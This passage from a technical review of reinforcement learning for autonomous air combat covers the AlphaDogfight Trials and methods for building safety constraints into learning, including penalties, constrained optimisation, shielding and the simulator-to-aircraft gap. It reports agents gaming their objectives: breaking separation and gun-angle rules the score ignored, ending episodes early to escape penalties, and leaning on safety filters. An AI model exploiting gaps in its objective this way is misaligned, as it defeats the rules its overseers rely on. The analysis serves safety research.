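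A league includes opponents other than past versions of the agent. Heron Systems, the small company that won the trials, used 102 agents with different rewards, network designs and ways of controlling the aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives exact proportions for a racing agent, which raced its own past versions 75 percent of the time and one of 20 fixed opponents the rest of the time. Four of the fixed opponents had learned to race alone, unaware of other racers, and took risks that the agent would not have met in copies of itself. The same reasoning applies to dogfights, because a human pilot won't fly like a copy of the agent either.

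Shield AI used a league for its X-62A agents and reports that they completed millions of simulated dogfights a day. A million one-minute fights add up to almost two years of flying. Because a league only measures which agent wins, the company's pilots and engineers set the learning objectives and checked the resulting behaviour.

Some accounts exaggerate how much the agents practiced. Brett Darcey, Heron's vice president, said in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020) that the winning agent had 31 years of simulated flying. Aviation Week wrote of "billions of dogfights", but a billion fights in 31 years would last about one second each. Heron's figure of 4 billion referred to time steps, which Darcey thought were a tenth of a second long. At that length, 4 billion steps add up to less than 13 years, not 31.

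### The AlphaDogfight Trials

Eight teams took part: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. In November 2019 and January 2020 they competed against APL's agents. The weakest APL agents flew straight and level like a cruise missile, and the strongest had learned by self-play. A week before the first trial, Heron's agents struggled to fly the aircraft at all.

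The final ran from 18 to 20 August 2020. The teams faced APL's agents on the first day and each other on the second, and the best four went into a knockout on the third. DeMay and colleagues report that Heron beat Aurora 17–2 and Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI 13–2 in the semifinals. Heron then beat Lockheed Martin 16–4 to win the event.

Most fights in the final ended in the first nose-to-nose exchange. Lockheed Martin's agent made 7 percent more hits than Heron's, but from farther away, so each did less damage. Inside 800 feet, Lockheed Martin's agent tended to turn away and prepare for the next pass, while Heron's kept closing in.

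During training, the agent's developers had multiplied both aircraft's health by ten to give it more practice at shooting. They suspect this taught it that a single exchange rarely decides a fight. They also hadn't included the opponent's health in its observations, so it sometimes gave up fights it had almost won.

Heron started with soft actor-critic too, but switched to proximal policy optimisation (PPO) when its agents stopped improving. PPO learns from fights flown by the current policy and limits how much each update can change that policy. Heron also kept its agent to about ten commands a second and rewarded smooth control. Ben Bell, its lead developer, told Aviation Week that the agent won many of its exchanges with Lockheed Martin's because this made its aim steadier.

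The champion, the Heron agent, then fought a human F-16 pilot with the call sign "Banger", a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course with more than 2,000 flying hours. Banger flew from a replica cockpit, wearing a virtual-reality headset. The agent won all five fights, mostly with quick kills as the aircraft first met. Banger lasted longest in the fifth, when he took the fight down towards the hard deck. Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a graduate of the course 5–0.

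The agents had some large advantages. They received the exact state of both aircraft, and Justin Mock, a commentator at the event, told Aviation Today (2020) that this never happens in real combat. APL designed Banger's display to give him similar information, but he had to find it and read it while flying. But he didn't have to endure high g, and unlike the agent, he could learn between fights and change his tactics. Darcey readily agreed that the agent had a great advantage and said the aim was to show that the technology deserved to be taken seriously.

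The Johns Hopkins account attributes Heron's success to "aggressive and highly accurate forward gun attacks", which nobody at Heron had programmed. Darcey told Overt Defense that the reward depended mainly on the angle and distance to the target. He thinks that once every agent in the league could defend well against attacks from behind, many fights ended in draws, and the agents that found the head-on shot began to win.

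### What the score left out

Practice rules restrict that winning shot. DeMay and colleagues don't mention this restriction, although they list perfect information among the unrealistic features of the trials. Col. Daniel Javorsek, who managed ACE at the time, told Aviation Week that both aircraft "were violating routinely" the 500-foot minimum separation and the 135-degree limit on gun attacks. These rules already existed, and the U.S. Air Force had reissued its manual for practice combat only six weeks before the final.

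The simulated gun worked only within 3,000 feet, and AFMAN 11-214 now bans head-on gun attacks within 9,000 feet, so every successful head-on shot would violate the manual. The damage formula made this worse because it awarded the most damage at 500 feet, exactly where aircraft begin to break the separation rule.

Banger believed the rules had affected him more than the agent. Years of practice had made him uncomfortable with flying at another aircraft or taking a high-angle shot, and "the AI would exploit that", he said. He added that he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take that shot in a real war. The tactic may be good in combat, but an agent that relies on it isn't safe to practise with.

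Hefron, who later managed ACE, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the simulations also had no rules on how "not to break the airplane" and that the programme added these before live flight. The news site DIGIT reported, however, that Heron's agent had to avoid excessive g. Hefron's account fits the published evidence better, at least for Lockheed Martin's agent, because none of its reward terms covers load factor, which is measured in g.

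Heron's agents got better at avoiding the hard deck, a rule that the score did include. In earlier trials, they flew into it in almost half of their defensive fights. The company made avoiding it a priority for the final, and when Banger tried to exploit the old weakness in the fifth fight, the agent stayed above 1,000 feet. This suggests that the agents broke the other rules because the score didn't penalize them for it, and that they could have learned to follow those rules to some degree.

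It is less clear how reliably a penalty can enforce a rule. One of Lockheed Martin's later versions, with the altitude penalty in its reward, still lost three of its 300 test fights by hitting the hard deck. That rate may be acceptable in a contest but would be terrible in an aircraft with people on board. The hard deck was also an easy rule to learn, because breaking it ended the fight at once. By contrast, an agent that passes 300 feet from its opponent in the simulator keeps flying, unless someone adds a penalty or uses a stricter method that builds constraints into learning.

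### Methods since the trials

Later work has tried to make learning quicker and the agents more adaptable. In 2022 a team from the Air Force's AI programme with MIT joined ACE and prepared a liquid time-constant network for live flight within six months, according to Search, who contrasts this with ACE timelines that can run to years. In an ordinary recurrent network, which carries information from one moment to the next, each artificial neuron has a fixed way of combining old information with new. In a liquid network, the neuron's state $x$ follows an equation of the form

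$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\left(\frac{1}{\tau} + f\right)x + fA$$

where $\tau$ and $A$ are constants that the network learns and $f$ depends on the current input and state. The neuron therefore responds on a timescale of $\tau/(1+\tau f)$. If $\tau$ is one second, the neuron takes about a second to respond when $f$ is 0 and a fifth of a second when $f$ is 4. The network can react quickly to a sudden change and slowly to a gradual one. Search doesn't report how well it flew, so the six months are evidence of fast preparation only.

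Search's own experiments in the tunnel were less encouraging for reinforcement learning. He used PPO to train a recurrent network and a simpler one, with rewards that grew as they passed a series of targets. Both reached the end on some runs but not reliably, and they did worse when he gave them the aircraft's own state as well as the distances from the walls. A denser grid of distance sensors didn't help either. A network that learned by copying an existing autopilot did succeed, and so did a simple hand-built controller. This was a week-long study by one person, so it is weak evidence of what reinforcement learning can achieve with more effort. Search sensibly concludes that designers should choose the simplest method that does the job reliably.

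Dogfighting is the most common learning task, according to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024), but researchers have moved on to larger fights. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies hierarchical learning to teams of F-16s and older A-4s in JSBSim. Its simulated weapon reaches 3.5 kilometres across an eight-degree span, which makes hits much easier than in the trials. For groups fighting beyond visual range, *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) combines reinforcement learning with an evolutionary search that periodically creates variants of the policy and tests them in combat. Its pool of opponents starts with a hand-written expert. *BVR Sim* (2026) offers an open, fast simulator for this kind of long-range fight.

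Self-play is now the dominant way to produce opponents for aerial contests, according to *AgilePE* (2026), which trains drones to chase and evade each other. It has the same weakness as the trials, because two agents that both ignore a rule can keep improving without either learning to follow it. Greco (2026), in a thesis on close-range combat at the Politecnico di Milano, defines the task to include respecting the flight envelope and safety limits, as well as controlling the aircraft and outplanning the opponent.

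## Building the constraints into learning and exploration

The simplest way to teach an agent a rule that its score left out is to subtract a penalty whenever the agent breaks it. Suppose a win is worth 1, and a certain head-on manoeuvre raises the chance of winning by 0.2 but takes the jet inside the minimum separation 1 percent of the time. With a penalty of $P$ per violation, using the manoeuvre changes the expected reward by

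$$0.2 - 0.01P$$

This is positive for any $P$ below 20. Even with a penalty of 10, when a win is worth only 1, the agent still gains 0.1 per fight, so reinforcement learning will make the manoeuvre more common. A penalty lowers the reward for a violation but does not forbid it.

The designer can't easily set the right penalty in advance, because it depends on how often the manoeuvre goes wrong. If the manoeuvre breaks the rule in one fight in a thousand, the penalty needed to deter it rises from 20 to 200. The designer also doesn't know which manoeuvres the agent will discover. Setting an enormous penalty can fail too, because an untrained agent breaks rules constantly and may learn to stay away from the opponent instead of learning to fight.

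Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, encountered both problems with a simulated four-legged robot. They rewarded it for running in a wide circle but penalized it for leaving a safe zone narrower than the circle. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot collected the reward but accumulated massive penalties for leaving the zone. With a weight of 5, it kept the penalties low but never learned to earn any reward.

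Air combat simulators also use fixed penalties. *Light Aircraft Game* (2025) describes an open environment in which the penalty for flying too low ranges from −1 to 0, while critical events in the fight bring much larger rewards. An agent may therefore earn more total reward by dipping below the danger altitude for a kill, much as Lockheed Martin's selector could gain from a low shot in the AlphaDogfight Trials.

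### Putting a limit on the average

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, with states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. In a constrained Markov decision process, the designer takes the rule out of the reward and gives it a separate score, the cost. The cost might be 1 for a fight with a violation and 0 for a clean one. The problem is then

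$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$, $J_C(\pi)$ is its expected total cost, and $d$ is a limit that the designer chooses. The designer no longer has to guess a price and can choose a limit that means something, such as two violations per thousand fights.

The usual way to solve this is the Lagrangian method, which brings back the penalty but lets the computer adjust its weight. The agent learns to maximise $J(\pi) - \nu J_C(\pi)$, and after each round of learning the computer changes the weight $\nu$ according to

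$$\nu_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\ \nu_k + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how fast it moves. If the agent breaks the rule too often, violations become more expensive. If it has allowance to spare, they become cheaper.

Suppose again that $d = 0.002$ and $\alpha = 100$, and that the agent currently uses the head-on manoeuvre in every fight. In one update, the agent flies a batch of fights and the computer finds an average cost of 0.01. The learning algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that increase reward minus $\nu$ times cost, and the computer then raises $\nu$ by $100 \times (0.01 - 0.002) = 0.8$. If $\nu$ started at zero, the manoeuvre's extra reward outweighs its penalty until $\nu$ reaches 20, which takes 25 updates. After that the agent learns to avoid the manoeuvre, the average cost drops below the limit, and $\nu$ begins to fall by up to 0.2 per update.

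*Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation* (2026) applies this method to a drone that has to fly among obstacles. Alongside the ordinary critic, it trains a second one to estimate future cost, so the algorithm can work out which actions led to trouble. The cost also starts before a collision. Once the nearest obstacle is closer than a threshold $d_{\text{safe}}$, the cost is

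$$\frac{d_{\text{safe}} - d_{\min}}{d_{\text{safe}}}$$

where $d_{\min}$ is the distance to the obstacle. For a fighter with a threshold of 1,500 feet, a pass at 1,200 feet would cost 0.2 even if the rule only required 1,000. The agent learns from near misses this way, but the limit $d$ now applies to average closeness and no longer counts violations.

### Why a limit on the average is weaker than "never"

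In the example, the best policy within the limit still uses the manoeuvre in one fight in five, because a fifth of 0.01 is 0.002, exactly the limit. This policy satisfies the constraint but breaks the rule about 2,000 times in a million fights.

An average also may not show where the violations happen. If the average rate is at the official limit of 0.2 percent, but all the violations occur in the one fight in ten that starts nose to nose, the rate in those fights is 2 percent. A pilot who flies against the agent from that start faces a risk ten times the limit.

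Achiam and colleagues discount future costs as they do future rewards, which weakens the limit further. With the discount factor Lockheed Martin used for its fighting policies, a violation ten seconds into the fight would hardly count, so an agent could meet a discounted limit by breaking the rule late.

If $d$ is set to zero, $\nu$ can never fall, because costs are never negative and so $J_C(\pi_k) - d$ can't be either. Every accident raises $\nu$ permanently, including accidents caused by the random actions an agent tries while it explores. Even so, no final value of $\nu$ is guaranteed to be high enough. A manoeuvre with the same benefit that breaks the rule once in 10,000 fights is still worth doing on average until the penalty reaches 2,000. As $\nu$ rises, the reward for fighting well also matters less. Achiam and colleagues saw something similar when they started $\nu$ at 1,000 in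 their simplest tasks. The agents met the limit but could earn substantially less reward.

A limit of zero is also hard to check by sampling. If an agent breaks a rule once in 10,000 fights, a batch of 1,000 fights will contain no violations about 90 percent of the time. The average cost in those batches is zero, so the agent gets no signal that anything is wrong.

### Constrained policy optimisation

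The Lagrangian method is only supposed to meet the limit by the end of learning. In experiments by Achiam and colleagues, it kept the four-legged robot roughly within its limit for about 350 updates. Then the robot learned to run and went far over the limit before the penalty had grown enough to prevent it.

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the method that Achiam and colleagues propose, aims to stay close to the limit after every update. It calculates the penalty weight afresh each time, using data from the current policy $\pi_k$ to estimate how a small change would affect both reward and cost. It then looks for the new policy $\pi$ that solves

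$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[A(s,a)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[A_C(s,a)] \le d, \quad D(\pi, \pi_k) \le \delta$$

The advantage $A(s,a)$ is how much more reward an action brings than the current policy's average choice in that state, and $A_C(s,a)$ is the same quantity for cost. $D$ measures how much the two policies differ in the actions they choose. The step size $\delta$ has to be small because the estimates come from data collected with the old policy and become unreliable for a policy that behaves very differently. If no small change can bring the cost back within the limit, CPO ignores reward for one update and only reduces the cost.

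CPO comes with a mathematical bound on how far an update can overshoot:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the last term is about $1400\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the bound allows an overshoot of 140, which places no limit on violations because even a jet that broke a rule at every step would accumulate a discounted cost of only 100.

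CPO did much better in practice than its bound suggests. It kept violations near the limit in all the tasks that Achiam and colleagues tried. In the simplest tasks it followed the limit almost exactly, so the agents committed nearly all the violations they were allowed. Researchers still build on CPO, for example in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), but CPO itself controls only the average level of violations.

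### Ending the fight, masking and shielding

A designer can also end the episode at the first violation, as the AlphaDogfight Trials did when an aircraft went below the hard deck. The agent then loses the reward from the rest of the fight. That loss is large early in the fight but almost zero in the last second, and an agent that would receive only penalties if the fight continued gains by ending it.

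Squires, Odom and Kira (2025), in *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars*, observed this with simulated cars. Running off the road or getting too close to the car ahead ended the episode, but speeding didn't. An agent that learned from reward alone mostly avoided crashes but ignored the speed limit. Several agents that learned to keep a violation score low crashed early, because a crash added 1 to the score and a long drive full of minor violations added more. The equivalent in a dogfight would be an agent that dives below the minimum altitude to end the episode before close passes raise its score.

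Masking removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. Suppose a policy gives probabilities of 0.5 to pulling up, 0.3 to flying level and 0.2 to pushing the nose down. Near the altitude floor, the mask sets the probability of pushing the nose down to zero and rescales the others to 0.625 and 0.375. This works well for a short list of actions. A fighter's stick moves continuously, so the designer would have to narrow its range instead, for example by capping the commanded load factor at 6.8 g. Such a cap works better for limiting load factor, which responds quickly to the stick, than for maintaining separation, which depends on what both aircraft do over the next several seconds.

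Shielding lets the agent choose any action and then checks it. If the action is unsafe, the checker, often called a safety filter, replaces it with a safe one. Like the predictive constraints described earlier, the filter has to predict beyond the next moment. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example with a pendulum that must stay within about 57 degrees of upright. The filter simulates the agent's action for one step, followed by up to 100 steps under a backup controller. If the pendulum leaves the permitted range at any point in the simulation, the filter uses the backup controller's action instead.

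The designer also has to decide what the agent learns when the filter replaces its action. The learning algorithm can record the agent's original choice and the reward that followed, which makes the filter part of the environment. It can do the same but subtract a penalty from the reward each time the filter intervenes, or it can record the filter's action as though the agent had chosen it. This decision had a large effect on the results.

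### Do agents come to depend on the filter?

An agent that always learns with a filter may never learn to be safe without one. If the filter catches every dive towards the floor, the agent has little reason to stop diving. Hamilton and colleagues tested this with 880 agents. They trained ten agents, from different random starting points, in each of 88 set-ups that varied the filter, the way interventions were recorded and the learning algorithm. They then tested every agent 100 times with its filter on and 100 times with it off.

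The tasks were the pendulum and docking one spacecraft with another in two or three dimensions, so none involved an aircraft. The approaching spacecraft started 100 to 150 metres away and had to come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres per second, while obeying a speed limit that fell as it got closer.

They found that agents sometimes became dependent on the filter. In the clearest case, agents that learned two-dimensional docking with a filter like the pendulum's, and without a penalty for interventions, succeeded in 92 percent of tests with the filter and 34 percent without it. With a penalty, success fell less, from 73 to 46 percent. In three-dimensional docking, agents trained with the penalty did slightly better without the filter (92 percent) than with it (89 percent). On the pendulum, the same kind of filter made no difference to success, whether or not training included the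 penalty. Even within one set-up, some agents became dependent and others didn't, because of the random starting point alone.

The results for another filter, which used a safe region worked out in advance, are more informative because they include violations. The table shows results for two-dimensional docking with PPO, the algorithm Heron Systems switched to for its dogfighting agent.

| How the agent learned | Success with filter | Success without filter | Steps in violation per run, without filter |
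|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 132 |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1.1 |
| Filter, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Filter, penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 1.2 |
| Filter, its actions recorded as the agent's | 0% | 0% | 18 |

Agents that trained with a filter and no penalty learned to dock but relied on the filter to keep them within the speed limit. With the filter, they needed correction in 242 of an average of 349 steps. Without it, they succeeded almost as often but broke a safety limit in 155 of an average of 230 steps. The success rate doesn't show this reliance, so for an agent that has to follow training rules, the number of violations matters more.

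The penalty made far more difference than the filter. With a penalty, agents broke a limit about once per run whether or not they trained with a filter, though the filter did raise their success rate. The agents in the last row had runs of only 18 steps on average, which keeps their number of violations down, but nearly all of those steps were in violation. Hamilton and colleagues suspect that the filter's corrections stopped these agents from exploring enough.

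They recommend a plain penalty without a filter as the most effective way to learn, and a penalty with a filter if the agent has to stay safe during training. This fits their data, but the tasks were easy compared with a dogfight because the agents had perfect information and no opponent. An opponent who keeps driving the agent towards its limits would probably make it more likely to rely on a filter. Soft actor-critic, the algorithm behind Lockheed Martin's agent, also never succeeded in more than 6 percent of tests at two-dimensional docking with this filter, which is too poor a performance to show much about filters.

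Hamilton and colleagues also tried to replicate earlier studies of safe reinforcement learning and found unfair comparisons in them, such as giving only the "safe" agents an easier range of starting positions. Almost all the claimed improvements disappeared once they corrected for these, which is a good reason to read newer results with some care.

### A small aircraft that learned without a violation

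The experiment by Squires and colleagues is closer to the fighter problem because it includes a simulated fixed-wing aircraft, which weighs about seven kilograms and flies at 15 to 20 metres per second. The aircraft had to pass five waypoints while staying within speed and pitch limits and above a floor of 400 metres. The experimenters placed some waypoints higher or lower than it could safely reach, to give the agent an incentive to break the rules.

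The filter used a control barrier function, which limits how quickly a safety margin may shrink. In each step of a tenth of a second, the smallest of the aircraft's margins could shrink by at most half. The altitude margin allowed for the height the aircraft would lose while levelling out, so a steep dive used up the margin long before the aircraft reached the floor.

The agent with this filter had no unsafe episodes during training. Each of the five methods without it, including CPO and a Lagrangian method, had at least 10,000 unsafe episodes. CPO and the Lagrangian method got close to zero safety cost only towards the end of training, and they never learned to fly the course. The filtered agent earned almost as much reward as an agent that ignored safety, and part of the difference came from waypoints the filtered agent couldn't safely reach.

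The simplest version of the filter worked about as well as the most sophisticated one and had to intervene least often. It replaced the agent's command with a full recovery manoeuvre, levelling the wings and raising the nose, without trying to stay close to the original command. Squires and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to avoid such a disruptive correction. An agent may therefore learn to depend less on a disruptive filter than on a gentle one, at least on this task.

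The record of zero violations is less impressive than it looks, however. The filter predicted the aircraft's motion with the same equations the simulator used, so its predictions were always right and a proof guaranteed that there would be no violations. A filter on a real aircraft has to work with a model that is slightly wrong. The simulation also included no other aircraft to avoid.

### Whether to keep the filter after learning

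Researchers disagree about what should happen to the filter after training. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, want to remove it. They argue that an agent may never learn a rule if the filter always enforces it, and that a penalty alone depends too much on its weight. So they train the agent in simulation with both a filter, which prevents the worst actions, and an extra reward term, which favours actions that don't need correcting. A humanoid robot trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs in the real world with no filter running.

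Other methods treat the agent and filter as a permanent pair. The reward in *FAITH* (2026) contains no safety term. One part of the system learns the task and another learns to keep it safe, so no single policy has to balance the two goals. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter during and after learning so that the policy learns to "cooperate with the filter" and avoids needless corrections. According to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), filtering during learning need not reduce the performance an agent can eventually reach. That proof covers the agent and filter working together and doesn't establish that the agent is safe without the filter.

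Results from individual tasks differ on whether agents come to depend on a safety filter used during learning. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a drifting car needed heavy correction at first and less as it learned. *Learning When to Act* (2026) reports that agents controlling a cart-pole and a quadrotor drone held their targets much less well when trained without the filter and its penalty. It presents dependence on the filter as a benefit, describing the filter as a safety floor that the policy "can leverage".

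For a fighter, it makes sense to keep a filter in the aircraft but develop an agent that rarely needs it. This is especially important on the X-62A, whose safety trips disengage the agent instead of correcting its command. If an agent had learned to rely on small corrections, the trips would repeatedly disengage it during fights.

The Air Force Research Laboratory planned a similar division of labour for a hypothetical test called "Have Leash", in which a learned agent would fly the X-62A or a Learjet into formation with a crewed aircraft. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analysed the plan for hazards. The agent would learn with "soft safety constraints", which are desirable but not required. A separate filter would handle collision avoidance and keep the aircraft within the airspace boundary, with the trips and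 a safety pilot as backups.

### When learning itself has to be safe

Violations in these simulations hurt no one, and some are useful, because an agent that has never come close to the altitude floor has no data about what happens there. *FAITH* keeps old records of unsafe moments so that its safety estimates still account for them as the policy improves. An agent that finishes learning before it flies can break the separation rule thousands of times in training, as long as it no longer does so in flight.

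Safe exploration matters again if the agent keeps learning in the air. Continued learning could help because the real aircraft never behaves quite like the simulated one, and damage or ice can change its handling mid-flight. But to learn, the agent must try commands whose results it doesn't yet know, now with people on board.

Methods that limit the average number of violations are of little use here. They estimate how often a policy breaks the rules by counting its violations, and the first one might be a midair collision. A filter can act before the first violation, and Hobbs and colleagues note that run time assurance can be used during learning as well as afterwards. But the filter also needs a model of the aircraft. If the agent is relearning how to fly because a wing is damaged, the filter's model of a healthy aircraft is wrong too.

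The amount of experience an agent needs is another obstacle to learning in flight. Just filling the memory that Lockheed Martin's agent learned from would take about 28 hours of flying, so an agent could realistically make only small adjustments in flight to a policy that already works. Even these complicate testing, because they change the policy slightly after engineers have checked it.

Research on this has reached crewed aircraft, at least at the design stage. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) covers controlling a drone's attitude when its dynamics are uncertain. It cites a 2021 conference paper on reinforcement learning for the Cessna Citation II, a crewed business jet, using a controller that adapts while it operates. It also cites field experiments with learned controllers on drones. The drone work is weak evidence for a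 fighter, because a drone has no crew aboard who could die if the controller learns something wrong and the aircraft crashes.

For the X-62A, engineers changed the agents between flights and did the training only on the ground. This gave them most of the benefit of real flight experience with much less risk.

### A pilot's advice as a learning constraint

Shield AI's closure rule was a pilots' rule of thumb that tied closing speed to range. Training against a league of simulated opponents was unlikely to produce such a rule. A fast approach might make a human pilot uneasy, but the league rewarded it if the attack succeeded.

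A rule like this is also easier to learn from than a minimum-separation rule. Suppose the agent approaches from 3,000 feet and crosses the 1,000-foot limit 15 seconds later. If the cost depends on separation alone, the agent incurs none until it crosses the limit, and at 50 steps a second the algorithm has to trace the violation back through 750 steps. The illustrative closing-speed formula given earlier sets a limit of 100 feet per second at a range of 1,500 feet. An agent closing at 160 feet per second would exceed that by 60 and could incur a cost immediately, while slowing down would still help.

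Shield AI calls the rule a constraint but doesn't specify how its engineers built it into training. They may have subtracted a penalty from the reward, limited average violations, or filtered the agent's commands, and each would support a different claim about the trained agent. With a penalty, a fast approach would lower the agent's total reward in most fights. A filter would prevent fast approaches in simulation but might leave the agent dependent on the filter. The company's aim of "near-zero" violations is consistent with either a small limit on average violations or a well-chosen penalty.

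The company hasn't published its reward terms, penalty weights or cost limits, or the number of violations its agents committed in their final simulated fights. Lockheed Martin has still given the most detailed public account of how a DARPA dogfighting agent was rewarded, but that agent never had to keep a minimum distance from its opponent. Officials have described the later agents only in general terms, telling Air & Space Forces Magazine that the agent was rewarded for doing the right thing and corrected for doing the wrong thing. Valpiani said live flights began only when simulations showed the agent was routinely safe, but he gave no violation rate.

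## From the simulator to the aircraft

A policy that keeps every safety rule in simulation may still break some in the real aircraft, because it learned to follow them in a simulated one. The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between an agent's behavior in the simulator and its behavior in the real aircraft. Errors in the simulator's physics cause part of this gap, as do late data, slow updates and opponents with unfamiliar habits. Even a small gap can cause a violation if the agent flies close to a limit, as agents rewarded for winning often do.

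### How a compliant policy breaks a rule

Take the jet from the earlier example, diving at 45 degrees and 600 mph towards the 5,000-foot floor. If it levels out from dive angle $\gamma$ at a constant speed $V$ and load factor $N$, it loses a height of

$$\Delta z = \frac{V^2}{g}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{N - \cos\gamma}{N - 1}\right)$$

Pulling out of this dive at 6.8 g loses just under 1,200 feet. An agent that has practised the dive in simulation might learn to start pulling out 1,250 feet above the floor, so that it can chase its opponent for as long as possible. If the real wings produce 10 percent less lift than the simulated ones, the jet pulls only 6.1 g and loses about 1,340 feet. It goes 90 feet below the floor, even though the same policy kept the jet above it in simulation.

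Control surfaces also take time to move. Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026), in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, modelled this lag for a small drone with the equation

$$\frac{d\delta}{dt} = \frac{\delta_{\text{cmd}} - \delta}{\tau}$$

where $\delta$ is the actual position of the surface, $\delta_{\text{cmd}}$ is the commanded one, and $\tau$ is 0.05 seconds. After that time the surface has covered 63 percent of the distance. The throttle is much slower, with a $\tau$ of 0.4 seconds. Delays in sensors and software come on top of this. In the 45-degree dive, the jet descends 62 feet every tenth of a second, so a tenth of a second that the simulator left out is enough to use up the agent's 50 feet of spare height.

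A delay can also cause an error in the opponent's estimated bearing if the aircraft combines an old camera image with its current attitude and has rotated in between. Van Hamersveld and colleagues used a delay of 0.06 seconds in one of their simulated flights. A fighter turning at 6 g and 200 metres per second rotates by one degree in that time, which matters for a rule about who is in the line of fire.

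The update rate is easier to overlook. Suppose an agent corrects an error $e$ at a rate of $k$ times the error and holds that command until its next observation arrives, $\Delta t$ later. The error then changes according to

$$e_{n+1} = (1 - k\,\Delta t)\,e_n$$

With $k = 25$ per second and 50 updates a second, each update multiplies the error by 0.5. At 20 updates a second the factor is −0.25, so the aircraft overshoots a little and settles. At 10 updates a second the factor is −1.5, so each correction leaves a bigger error on the other side and the aircraft swings more and more widely.

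The drone team ran into this kind of mismatch. They had trained their policy with data arriving 40 to 50 times a second, but in early flights the telemetry came only 10 to 20 times a second. They list matching the two rates as one of their key insights. The early flights had other problems, including difficulty keeping the target in the camera's view, so the slow telemetry may not explain all of the failures.

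Sensor noise hardly affected the first agents on the X-62A. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that this aircraft and similar ones typically fly with simulated sensor inputs to keep tests simple. The interceptor drone had only a camera to find its target. Its developers simulated blur that grew with distance, errors that lasted about a second, and runs of missed detections. They did not simulate false detections, and on its first attempt against a real drone, the interceptor chased something else, perhaps a bird.

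A steady wind carries both aircraft along equally, so it barely affects their separation, but the edge of the airspace doesn't move. A jet that needs 11 seconds to reverse direction drifts about 930 feet in that time in a 50-knot wind, and an agent that learned in still air may not allow for that. Gusts can push the jet past its load factor limit. At 200 metres per second, a gust of 5 metres per second against the underside of the wings increases the angle at which the air meets them by 1.4 degrees. A jet pulling 6.5 g at an angle of 12 degrees would briefly pull almost 7.3 g, assuming lift grows in proportion to the angle.

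A jet gets lighter as it burns fuel, so the same lift produces more g. After it has burned fuel equal to a tenth of its initial weight, the lift that gave 6.3 g gives 7.0 g. Stores, which are the weapons and tanks under the wings, add weight and drag and make the aircraft slower to roll. Lockheed Martin's agent in the AlphaDogfight Trials received its fuel level as an input, so it could in principle learn to adjust. An agent without that input has to infer the effect of fuel from how the aircraft responds.

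The opponent may differ from those in the simulator as well. The drone's policy had practised mainly by chasing targets from behind. In simulated tests it caught 83 percent of targets from that position, 58 percent head on, and 47 percent when it approached at 45 degrees. A dogfighting agent that rarely met a certain kind of pass in its league could likewise perform worse in it, and the human pilot decides which passes the agent meets.

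The last difference, unrelated to physics, was in the time since the engagement began, which the drone's policy at first received as an input. In simulation, this time never exceeded the length of an episode. In the air, the program ran continuously while the operator switched its control of the aircraft on and off, so the clock climbed far beyond the values the policy was trained on and the drone behaved unpredictably. The developers removed the input, which had added nothing useful.

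### Better models and deliberately varied ones

The obvious remedy is a more accurate simulator. Engineers fly the aircraft, record its motion and fit the equations of the flight model to the data. For lift, the drone team used

$$C_L = C_{L_0} + C_{L_\alpha}\,\alpha + C_{L_{\delta_e}}\,\delta_e$$

where $C_L$ measures lift independently of speed and size, $\alpha$ is the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and $\delta_e$ is the elevator deflection. They chose the three coefficients that gave the smallest total squared error.

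The fit depends on the quality of the measurements. On the first of three flights, the team used the flight controller's estimate of the angle of attack and got 1.3 for $C_{L_\alpha}$, the coefficient for how fast lift grows with that angle. On the next two, they measured the angle with a small wind vane and got 3.1 and 2.9. They had also switched off the stabilisation, which tends to move several controls at once, so the vane may not account for the whole difference. Still, a simulator based on the first flight would have had less than half the correct lift response.

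Even the better fits left errors in lift and drag that persisted from one moment to the next, which suggested that the equations were missing something. The team suspected that their simple thrust model was the cause. They judged the result "good enough" and relied on a second remedy to deal with the remaining errors.

Domain randomisation means varying the simulator's parameters during learning. Each episode uses a slightly different aircraft, perhaps a heavier one with weaker lift, and the agent has to find one policy that works for all of them. The algorithm looks for

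$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\big[J(\pi, \xi)\big]$$

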